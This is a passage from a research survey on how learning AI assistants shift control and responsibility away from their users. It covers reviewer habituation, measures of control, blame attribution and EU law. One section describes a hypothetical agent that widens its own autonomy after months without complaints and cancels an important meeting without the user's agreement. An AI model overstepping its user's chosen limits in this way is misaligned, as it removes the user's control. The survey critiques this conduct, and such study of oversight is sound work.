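*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. It rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while written comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

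Yu and colleagues consider the best explanation to be habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. They found that approval depended more on a reviewer's experience than on the date. But each reviewer gains experience over time, and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the data can hardly separate the two effects. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, which is evidence that reviewers did not become more lenient in general, but the same pattern would be expected if the agents improved. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, but this could be because they found less wrong. Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the rise in approval was justified because, as they acknowledge, they had no direct measure of code quality.

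### Experiments that switch memory on and off

Researchers could isolate the effect of learning by giving all participants the same model and randomly assigning them to have its memory on or off. Few have measured reliance this way, and no published experiment of this kind appears to have used an agent that acts for its user over months.

In the closest study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. The chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations in one group, information from a survey in another, and no personal information in the control group. Afterwards, participants had to propose unusual uses for a household object and could accept the AI's suggestions, some of which were impossible.

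Neither form of personalisation significantly increased the number of impossible suggestions that people accepted. The memory group accepted slightly more plausible suggestions than the control group (p = 0.027), but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests, and accepting a good suggestion isn't over-reliance.

Over the five days, participants in all three groups rated the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. The control group's chatbot remembered nothing between days, so learning cannot explain that group's change. People can evidently come to trust an assistant more just by using it. Without such a control group, researchers studying agents could wrongly attribute this growth in trust to memory.

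Other experiments with memory measure which answers people prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred the answer that used memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. When the instructions called for more personalisation, the share preferring the answer without memory rose to 49.3%. Memory doesn't automatically make an assistant more appealing. These preferences don't show how much people rely on the answers, because a user may dislike a personalised answer and still rely on it, or like it and check it carefully.

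In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that the risk comes from a personalised system improving its model of the user with each use while the user gets less practice at the task. They present this as a theory and report no new data. The clinical study they cite found that doctors detected fewer precancerous growths in unassisted colonoscopies after several months of routine AI assistance. That study was observational, and it concerns loss of practice rather than software that learns about its user.

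### When an agent should act, ask or hand back

Mirsky and colleagues propose that agents use explicit rules to decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand over control. Under such rules, an agent would weigh the benefit of acting against the burden of interrupting someone, and consider whether the action is reversible and the user is available.

A simple version, which is an illustration and not their formula, would have the agent ask whenever

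p · L > c

Here p is the estimated probability that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the burden of asking the user. Suppose p is 5% and asking takes a minute of the user's time. If moving a routine meeting by mistake takes ten minutes to repair, the expected loss is half a minute, which is less than the minute needed to ask, so the agent acts. If wrongly cancelling an important meeting does harm equivalent to losing 600 minutes, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so the agent asks.

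After months without complaints, the agent might lower p to 0.1%. The expected loss from cancelling the important meeting is then 0.6 minutes, so the agent would cancel it without asking, although the user never agreed to that. Mirsky and colleagues object to agents expanding their autonomy in this way. They accept that an agent can model how its behaviour affects what people delegate to it later, but they argue that greater autonomy should not replace respect for the limits the user has chosen.

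There are good reasons not to widen an agent's permissions automatically because it has a good record. Most of that record comes from routine actions, which reveal little about how the agent would handle rare and important ones. A lack of complaints may only mean that the user has stopped checking. Some people also want to decide certain things themselves, however reliable the agent is. But fixed limits can produce so many prompts that users approve them without reading. An agent could use its record to suggest a wider permission and leave the decision to the user.

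Claude Code already has some limits that stay in place however well the agent has performed. Rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, and auto mode ignores saved permissions as broad as "run any Python program". Anthropic opposes requirements that humans approve every action, and argues that regulators should focus on whether people can effectively monitor and intervene. Its own experiment with dangerous commands supports its opposition to such requirements, but a pause button isn't enough to make people able to intervene, because they also need attention and skill.

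Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, having a second person check long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates alongside later defects. Margondai and colleagues want systems to include "recovery mechanisms", which are planned ways to help people resume control by giving them time and reducing the flow of information. Neither paper tests its proposals. Margondai and colleagues add that a pause can restore attention, but restoring a faded skill takes practice. A developer whose agent has chosen the tests for six months may therefore need to choose some tests unaided before they can judge the agent's choices.

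## Who answers for what a learning machine does

Suppose the developer's coding agent publishes a change that deletes customer orders, because none of the tests it chose covered orders. The developer never read the faulty lines, the agent's maker has never heard of the shop, and the agent chose its tests from notes it had built up over six months. The shop's owner will still want someone to answer for the loss. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves the blame in such a case, but studies of real accidents suggest that the operator often gets it.

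### The argument that nobody is responsible

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) started much of this debate with an argument about operating manuals. A manual transfers control from maker to operator, because it lists what the machine will do in normal use. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Everyone knows that candles can start fires, so someone who burns down their house with one is responsible. The maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that. Sometimes neither had control, as when a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm. People then treat the loss as an accident and share the cost.

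Matthias argues that learning machines don't fit this scheme:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts by, so its maker cannot predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. The operator cannot predict it either, and often cannot supervise it, because the machine is too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
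4. For some of the machine's acts, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

He adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. Society therefore has to find a way to deal with the gap.

One of his examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but not how long any one passenger will wait. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors to find out what works, so the maker cannot remove them all without stopping the learning.

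### Control over one act and control over a risk

Few people would dispute that responsibility requires some control, but it matters what the control is over. Although the elevator's maker could not foresee that particular wait, they could foresee that a learning elevator would sometimes strand someone, and they chose to sell it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers.

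Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) take this reply further in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. If a military commander knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission and it kills civilians, the commander is to blame for that decision. The same goes for a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

This seems right and considerably narrows the gap. But it only applies to people who knew about the risk and had a real alternative. A company can delay a product, but a wheelchair user who depends on a robot arm to eat may have no alternative to using it.

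Learning also takes away more control in some designs than in others. Matthias's argument fits best when a machine experiments on the people around it, as the third machine in the bar game did by trying different policies on its players. SARI, by contrast, imitates its user's earlier commands and retrains only between uses. Its maker cannot know what it will learn in a particular kitchen, but can limit its share of control so that the user can always overrule it.

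Matthias points out that a learning machine's surroundings, including its users, take over some of the programmer's influence. A personal assistant's surroundings consist largely of one person, the operator. Holding the operator responsible for habits they taught the arm is fair only if they knew what they were teaching it. A CASA user deliberately demonstrates a new task, whereas a SARI user teaches the arm while only trying to open the fridge.

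The claim that operators cannot supervise the machine holds in Matthias's examples partly because of which examples he chose. One is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, so nobody there can check its results. Someone using a robot arm, by contrast, sits next to it and can watch it. But the monitoring experiments suggest that people who could supervise a machine gradually stop doing so when it works well.

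### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the responsibility gap. Large organisations have long caused harm to which many people contributed a little, with no individual deserving much blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A partly automated car has a driver, a manufacturer, software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, a licensing agency and a traffic authority. After a crash, each may have a good excuse. Machine learning worsens the problem because it makes the car's behaviour harder to predict and explain.

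They divide responsibility into four kinds, each of which can have its own gap. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the fridge arm.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How a gap could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong, based on intention, knowledge or control | Neither the user nor the maker could foresee that the arm would knock over the jar |
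| Moral accountability | Explaining one's actions to other people | The user cannot tell a guest why the arm moved |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explaining their decisions to citizens | A health service that supplied the arm cannot explain its behaviour, because the manufacturer keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm in advance | The engineers measure how much effort the arm saves, and nobody sees the user's fading skill as their concern |

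Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. Distinguishing the gaps matters because a remedy for one can leave the others open. Software that explains itself might show afterwards why the arm moved, even if nobody could have predicted the movement. A no-fault compensation fund pays for the jar, but it gives nobody a reason to prevent the next accident, and a rich company may treat its payments as a business cost.

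The gap in active responsibility is probably the most neglected one for learning assistants. The user studies of SARI, CASA and ILSA did not test whether users could still notice a wrong movement and take over. An engineer who relied on those results could sincerely believe the assistant was doing well.

### Is the gap a problem?

Some philosophers accept that nobody will be to blame for some accidents and see nothing wrong with that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view that Simpson and Müller published in 2016. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. According to Simpson and Müller, it can accept the same from learning machines, provided that they reduce the total risk and keep the risk to each person as low as is technically feasible.

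Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable. They object that the comparison with bridges assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care, while the dispute about AI is largely over what that standard should be. They also worry that "as low as technically feasible" leaves the decision to engineers, who may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. Courts have faced this problem with doctors and have moved away from letting medical opinion alone settle what counts as negligence.

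Matthias and his critics agree that nobody is to blame for the rover lost in the sandstorm. They disagree about how many other accidents with learning machines are nobody's fault, which depends on what makers could reasonably have tested. Nobody appears to have tested a shared-control robot arm with users who had relied on it for months, so a maker cannot yet show that the arm has passed an established test.

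### When the blame falls on the nearest person

After a serious accident, people rarely leave responsibility unassigned. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they tend to blame the human closest to the machine, even if that person had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in a "moral crumple zone" the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

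One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported human error as the main cause. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, and because that tank stayed full, they misjudged the level. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

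Her case of Air France Flight 447 is closer to that of an operator with a learning assistant, because the pilots may have lost skills by relying on automation. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again. The plane crashed less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

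The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus planes, where pilots monitor more than they steer. American news reports still focused on the crew's failure to understand the situation. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this plane.

Elish traces part of this pattern to formal rules. Under US aviation law, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

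Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, the machine had clearly not performed as designed, and investigators had months to find the software error before the accidents became widely known.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Neither the reactor's controls nor the autopilot learned from use, but the contrast with the Therac-25 suggests that learning assistants will tend to expose their operators to blame. If a robot arm has learned to head for the fridge and does so when its user wants a cup, it is working as its maker designed it to, and the user was there and could have stopped it.

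Matthias and Elish could both be right about the same accident, because the operator may get the full blame even when nobody had enough control to deserve it. The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona shows how this can happen. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking. A prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability, while the safety driver, who had been looking down, faced charges. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also assign some moral blame to Uber, for testing unfinished technology on public roads, and to the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests to attract technology companies.

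### Meaningful human control

One proposal, known as "meaningful human control", is to design systems so that somebody always has enough control for it to be fair to hold them responsible. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The most developed version, published by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven in 2018, sets two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its people and procedures, to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury follows the temperature but not the humidity. A robot arm tracks its user's reasons if it goes to the cup when the user wants the cup and slows down when a child reaches across the table.

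The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can and cannot do. This person must also know that others may rightly hold them responsible for the system's behaviour, and be able to fulfil that responsibility.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the machine directly. A driverless shuttle in its own lane could meet both, and a car could fail both even with a driver at the wheel. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that the conditions can be met by learning systems that reprogram themselves in ways that may not demonstrably follow people's reasons.

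A learning assistant can get better at tracking while tracing gets worse. After a year, the fridge arm may respond to its user's wishes more accurately than it did in the first week, but the user no longer knows what it has learned, and the engineers never knew. A company that measured only how often the arm did what the user wanted would miss the decline in tracing.

The tracing condition also protects operators less than it might seem to. It requires at least one suitable person, who could be an engineer at the company. Someone can then fairly be held responsible, but the public or a court may still blame the operator instead.

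### An operator whose skill has faded

A further rule from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues deals with the operator more directly. They take it from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability means having the skill, information, tools and time to control the system. Authority means being allowed to control it. People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and should be responsible only for what they have authority over. Ability, authority and responsibility are ranked by priority because nobody has a common unit for measuring them.

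The rule can hold when someone gets a robot arm and fail a year later, although nobody has changed the person's role.

| | First week | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The user steers daily and knows how the arm behaves | The user rarely steers and doesn't know what the arm has learned |
| Authority | The user may override the arm at any time | The same |
| Responsibility | The user answers for accidents | The same |

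Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe this problem in cars. A driver may have final authority over an automated vehicle but be unable to exercise it after losing awareness of the situation, or losing skill through lack of practice. They give a similar example of a manager who formally decides whom to hire but merely signs off on the software's recommendations.

The operator may not notice the mismatch, because assistance can leave people feeling in control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes this feeling as a basis for assigning moral and legal responsibility.

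The balance can be restored if the operator regains ability by practicing without assistance, or if authority and responsibility shrink to match what the operator can still do. Taking away authority would be a poor solution for disabled users, many of whom want to share control rather than hand it over. It would be fairer to let them keep the authority to override the arm and have the maker take more of the responsibility when they fail to do so. This would meet only half of the rule, because the user's authority would still exceed their ability, but they would be less exposed to blame for failing to do what they no longer can.

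Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also suggest that the system could move to a safe fallback state or draw the driver's attention back to the road, but a warning cannot restore a skill that has faded.

They also want every action of the system explicitly linked to the human decisions behind it. For a learning assistant, that would mean recording when it retrained, which of the user's movements it learned from and who set the limits on its share of control. After an accident, this record could show whether the user had taught the arm a dangerous movement or the maker had let it push too hard, though it would not show that the user understood any of this at the time.

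### How observers divide the blame

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) tested whether people blame the human more than the machine for a crash. Participants read short invented stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. In the shared-control stories, one driver steers and a second monitors and can intervene. A human or a machine can fill either role. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver was to blame and, in most of the studies, how much each had caused the death.

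In "bad intervention" stories, the first driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into a pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whichever driver made the mistake. In the first study, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 64 points, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In "missed intervention" stories, the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the second fails to intervene, so both are at fault. Here participants rated the human higher than the machine in all five studies, but the difference varied greatly.

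| Study | Participants in the analysis | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short stories, four types of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short stories, compared with one-driver cars | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The same articles, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

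Having a human present also reduced the blame on the machine. In the first study, a machine that was driving got a blame score of 57 when a human monitored it and 68 when another machine did, although it behaved identically in both stories. In the second study, a fully automated car scored about 76, compared with about 60 when a human monitored it.

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with carmakers, and that national safety rules may therefore be needed. The direction of the effect is well established for these stories. But the difference was less than 3 points out of 100 in the representative sample, which is the best guide to how a US jury might react. Such a small difference is a weak basis for predicting verdicts, and real jurors would also hear evidence and arguments that the participants did not.

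The five studies varied who was driving, who was monitoring and who made a mistake. None varied whether the machine could learn or whether the human had lost practice through using it, so they cannot show whether observers would accept lost practice as an excuse.

The results suggest that the operator's share of the blame could rise as an assistant learns, even though the operator does less of the steering. In the first weeks, the operator steers and the machine helps, so a typical accident might be one in which the machine wrongly interferes. Observers blame the machine for that. Months later, the machine does most of the work and the operator is supposed to watch. A typical accident is then one in which the machine errs and the operator misses it, and observers blame the operator at least as much as the machine.

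### What EU law requires of makers and users

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act makes some of these ideas legal requirements. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

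This resembles the rule that ability should match authority, but Article 26 does not specify how often an organisation must check that an overseer is still competent after months of assistance. Its duties also do not cover people who use a system privately, such as someone with a robot arm in their own kitchen, who has no employer required to train them.

The 2024 text also covers systems that continue to learn after sale. Article 15 requires makers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. Under Article 43, a maker does not need a new assessment for changes it determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment. For example, a maker could document from the start that the arm's share of control may rise to 0.8 as it learns.

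These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, mainly because technical standards were late, and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

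The same regulation may leave many assistants outside the high-risk rules. AI in a product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, but the regulation now excludes from that category any system whose only purpose is to assist users, add convenience or improve performance. The maker determines the intended purpose. A learning assistant that makes a machine easier to steer could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if it gradually takes over most of the steering, unless it qualifies as high-risk in another way.

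Robots that count as machinery will mostly follow separate rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU has moved machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, and these are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that makers of high-risk systems must still monitor their products after sale. For an assistant that learns, this monitoring may matter more than the assessment before sale, since its most important changes happen in the user's home.

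A different law, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, governs compensation for harm from products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without requiring the victim to prove negligence. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

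This largely answers Matthias's argument as far as compensation is concerned, because the maker cannot escape liability just by showing that it could not predict what the machine would learn. It does not settle who deserves moral blame. The victim must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, although courts can presume either point if it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

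The directive also allows courts to reduce the manufacturer's liability if the injured person was partly at fault. If a robot arm spills boiling water on its user, the manufacturer could argue that the user should have been watching and stopped it. A court would then have to decide how much attention and skill it can fairly expect from someone who has not had to steer the arm for a year.

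## How to measure a shift in control

A court judging how much skill to expect from someone after a year of AI assistance would want to know how much control that person still had. Researchers can measure this in several ways, but the measures can give opposite results for the same person.

### One operator in two different weeks

Suppose a woman uses a robot arm on her wheelchair to open the fridge, and the arm's software learns from each use, as SARI does. Researchers test her in the first week and again in the eighth. The figures in the table are hypothetical.

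| Measure | First week | Eighth week | Who seems to have gained control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average β while she steers | 0.2 | 0.7 | The machine |
| Share of task time she spends giving commands | 90% | 15% | The machine |
| Angle between her push and the arm's movement | 11° | 5° | The operator |
| Fridge opened with the assistance off | 8 of 10 tries | 5 of 10 | The machine |
| Arm redirected halfway to a cup it has learned by week 8 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The operator |
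| Arm redirected halfway to an object it has never handled | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | The machine |
| "I was in control", from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 5.5 | The operator |

The manufacturer could truthfully report that her control had grown, and a critic could truthfully report that it had shrunk.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* proposes the angle between her push and the arm's movement as a sign of felt control. In the first week, the software's direction differs from hers by 60° on average, but it has little weight, so the arm moves only 11° off her push. By the eighth week, the software's direction is within 7° of hers, and the arm moves 5° off her push even though the software has more than three times as much weight. A small angle can therefore mean either that the software has little weight or that it predicts her direction well.

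The average β understates the change because it covers only the moments when she is steering. If the arm moves by itself the rest of the time, her share of all commands falls from 72% (0.9 × 0.8) to under 5% (0.15 × 0.3).

Time spent giving commands has a different weakness, because it includes meaningless input. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024), 24 people used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles on a screen. In one version, the software drove the ball alone and used the key presses only to guess which bubble the player wanted. Many players said they pressed keys more or less at random, and some held one down. A player who held a key down the whole time would score 100% on this measure.

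With the assistance off, the woman opens the fridge in fewer of her ten tries in the eighth week than before. Her skill may have faded, but with so few tries, the drop could also easily be chance.

The two redirection tests give different results because the arm has learned only some of the objects. By the eighth week, she can switch to the familiar cup more reliably than before because the arm recognises what she wants and helps. With an unfamiliar object, she has to rely on her own steering. A study that used only familiar objects would miss the problem.

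### Scoring the human's share of a decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a single score for the human's causal contribution. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The score is

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, Y is everything the machine produced, and H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. If the machine's output determines the outcome, no uncertainty remains and the human's share is 0. The share is 1 if the output gives no information about the outcome.

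Suppose an assistant recommends yes or no equally often, and the operator departs from its advice 10% of the time in either direction. Yes and no are then equally common outcomes, so H(Z) is 1 bit, and

H(Z | Y) = −0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

The human's share is about 0.47. If the operator departs from the advice only 1% of the time, it is 0.08.

An operator who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the outcome. The score is therefore different from the fraction of decisions the human changed.

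Douer and Meyer also predict the share for an operator who makes the best possible use of the machine. It depends on how well the operator and the machine can each tell the two kinds of case apart. When both have the same priorities and the machine's ability is more than twice the operator's, the predicted share falls below 20%.

The main example is a weapon that identifies targets and either waits for a person to approve an attack or goes ahead unless a person stops it. Both versions get the same score because the model does not include time. A coding agent would likewise get the same score whether it asks for permission before acting or acts unless the user interrupts it.

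### Tests of the model

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions with 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. The students saw rectangles of varying height and had to reject defective items, which were taller on average. A red or green light showed how a computer had classified each item. Poor judges, human or computer, could classify about 69% of items correctly on their own, and good ones about 87%.

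| Student | Computer | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 other students, all poor judges, worked with two good computers. One computer had the same priorities as the students. With it, their predicted share was again 12%, but their measured share was 43%. The other computer caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65% of the intact items. The students relied on it much less, and their measured share was 85%, compared with a predicted 73%.

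Across the six conditions, predicted and measured averages correlated at 0.98. This shows that the model ranks the conditions well, but not that each prediction is accurate. When poor judges used a good computer with the same priorities as theirs, the human share was almost four times the prediction, because they kept overruling the computer even though it was better than they were. Their decisions were less accurate than the computer's own judgments, so a larger human share is not always desirable.

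The students' estimates of their own contribution followed the measured shares closely (a correlation of 0.94 across the six averages). But they seem to have based these estimates mostly on how good the computer appeared, and less on how much they had contributed. In questionnaires about assistants that learn, users might therefore report a smaller contribution because the assistant has visibly improved, even if they overrule it as often as before.

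People who watch a task judge the worker's contribution differently from the worker. For *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), Douer and Meyer repeated the task with 30 pairs of students, in which one worked and the other watched. The workers' measured share was 81% with a poor computer and 49% with a good one. On a seven-point scale, the workers rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the poor computer and 2.5 with the good one, while the observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, so the observers made less allowance for the better computer. Douer and Meyer also describe an earlier application of the model to a factory control room, where managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified.

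In all these laboratory tests, the computer's accuracy was fixed.

### When the assistant has learned to predict its user

The computer in the factory task had its own evidence about each item, whereas a personal assistant's evidence comes largely from its user's past behaviour. A low score therefore means something different for a personal assistant.

In two hypothetical households, a robot arm makes a drink every morning, tea or coffee, each about half the time. In the first, the software has learned to predict which drink its user wants. It is right on 99% of mornings, and she corrects it on the others. In the second, the software suggests the drink whose tin is fuller, and the user accepts this on 99% of mornings. Both users score 0.08, because the formula depends only on how often each suggestion leads to each drink. Yet the first user always gets the drink she wants. If her software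 had been right only 90% of the time in the first week, her score would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.08 as it improved, even though she got the drink she wanted every morning.

Douer and Meyer define the score as the human's unique contribution, meaning what the machine's output does not already determine. By that definition, 0.08 is correct for the first user, since almost every morning the arm would have made the same drink without her. But the arm can do this only because she taught the software what to make, and the score does not count that teaching.

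Their later measure for single events treats agreement differently. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), they compare what a person should have believed, given all the information, with what the machine's information alone and the person's information alone would have supported:

human share = D(all, machine only) / (D(all, machine only) + D(all, human only))

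D is a distance between two sets of probabilities. Suppose an inspector's own evidence makes a defect 80% likely, the computer's independent evidence also makes it 80% likely, and together they make it 94% likely. The combined belief is equally far from both, so the human's share is 0.5. When the two agree, this seems fairer than a score near 0. But the measure applies to beliefs about facts. The woman who wants tea does not work out from evidence that she wants it, so the measure cannot show whose wish prevailed.

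### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers have to intervene to tell the two households apart. They could replay the mornings without the user's input, give the user a different goal, or change what the arm suggests.

| Test | First household: the arm predicts its user | Second household: the user goes along with the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Score from ordinary use | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Replay without the user's input | Same drink on 99% of mornings | Same drink on 99% of mornings |
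| Ask the user to get the other drink | She gets it | She gets it, if she is able to overrule the arm |
| Have the arm suggest a drink at random | She corrects it when it is wrong (score 1) | She still accepts 99% of suggestions (score 0.08) |

A replay shows whether the user's input was needed on a given morning, but not whose choice the arm carried out. It is better suited to measuring how much a system achieves without meaningful input. *Continuous Three-Dimensional Control of a Virtual Helicopter* describes a similar test of a helicopter simulation that people steered with brain signals. Two untrained people watched a video of a helicopter while their brain signals drove a second one that they could not see. Anything the second helicopter achieved came from chance fluctuations in the signals. In the bubble game, a replay with random key presses would show how much of a player's score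 came from the software.

Changing the user's goal is a more informative test. If the second arm ignores corrections, its user will fail and the first user will pass. But the second user may always have been able to overrule the arm and never bothered. If so, she will get tea when a researcher asks her to, and the two households will again look the same. The test measures whether people can redirect the machine when they have a reason to, not whether they normally would.

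In a second study by Aronson and Short, 30 people in a public walkway tried to pick up a cup of sweets with a robot arm while software pulled the arm toward three points where there was no cup. When the software had half the control, they succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts. The 16 who had done worst then tried an easier version, in which the software had 20% of the control and the arm moved at half speed, and they succeeded 95% of the time. People can evidently work against misdirected help, but not reliably when it has half the control. The study had no trials without the interference, and the easier version changed two things at once, so it does not show how many of the failures were due to the software's share of control.

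These participants wanted a cup from the start. Aronson and Short also suggest measuring how quickly a system reacts when the user's goal changes. For the fridge arm, this would be the time between the request for a cup and the arm's turn toward it.

A redirection test can also fail to detect influence over what people want. In the bar game, even the participants whom the third machine had led to its own optimum could have moved the mouse wherever a researcher asked.

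Only the last test in the table detects a user who could overrule the arm but doesn't. The researchers occasionally replace the arm's suggestion with a random one, without warning the user, and compute the score from those mornings alone. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in permission prompts worked similarly. Planted suggestions have to be harmless and rare, or the user will learn to distrust the assistant. The software must also leave those mornings out of its training data.

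In Douer and Meyer's related second experiment, the students' share doubled when the computer's priorities differed from theirs. But they also rated that computer much less capable (3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9), although it could tell the two kinds of item apart equally well. Their share may have grown simply because they thought the computer was bad at the job.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) offers an alternative to entropy. It describes the person and the machine with a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify what influences what, and scores how blameworthy an action is compared with another. Such a model could represent the difference between the households if it included the path from the user's past choices to the arm's present suggestion. Researchers would still need interventions like those above to measure the strength of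 that path.

### Separating the machine's learning from the operator's

Entropy scores assume that the behaviour of both human and machine is stable. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model does not directly apply while either is still learning, and suggest recalculating the score at intervals. In their experiments, they gave students 50 practice decisions with each computer and used the next 50 for their analysis.

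That would not work well for the fridge arm. Someone who departs from the assistant's suggestion 1% of the time has a 61% chance of following it 50 times in a row, which would give a score of 0. At one decision a day, 50 decisions take seven weeks, during which the assistant keeps changing. Researchers could instead save a copy of the assistant in the eighth week, switch off its learning and collect many decisions in a few days.

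Saved copies also help with a larger problem, which is that the operator learns too. Researchers can't return a person to their first-day state as they can the software, but they can recruit newcomers and test all four combinations of new or experienced operators with first-day or adapted software. The table gives invented figures for the share of task time that people spend steering.

| | First-day software | Eighth-week software |
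|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 90% | 40% |
| Operator with eight weeks of practice | 70% | 15% |

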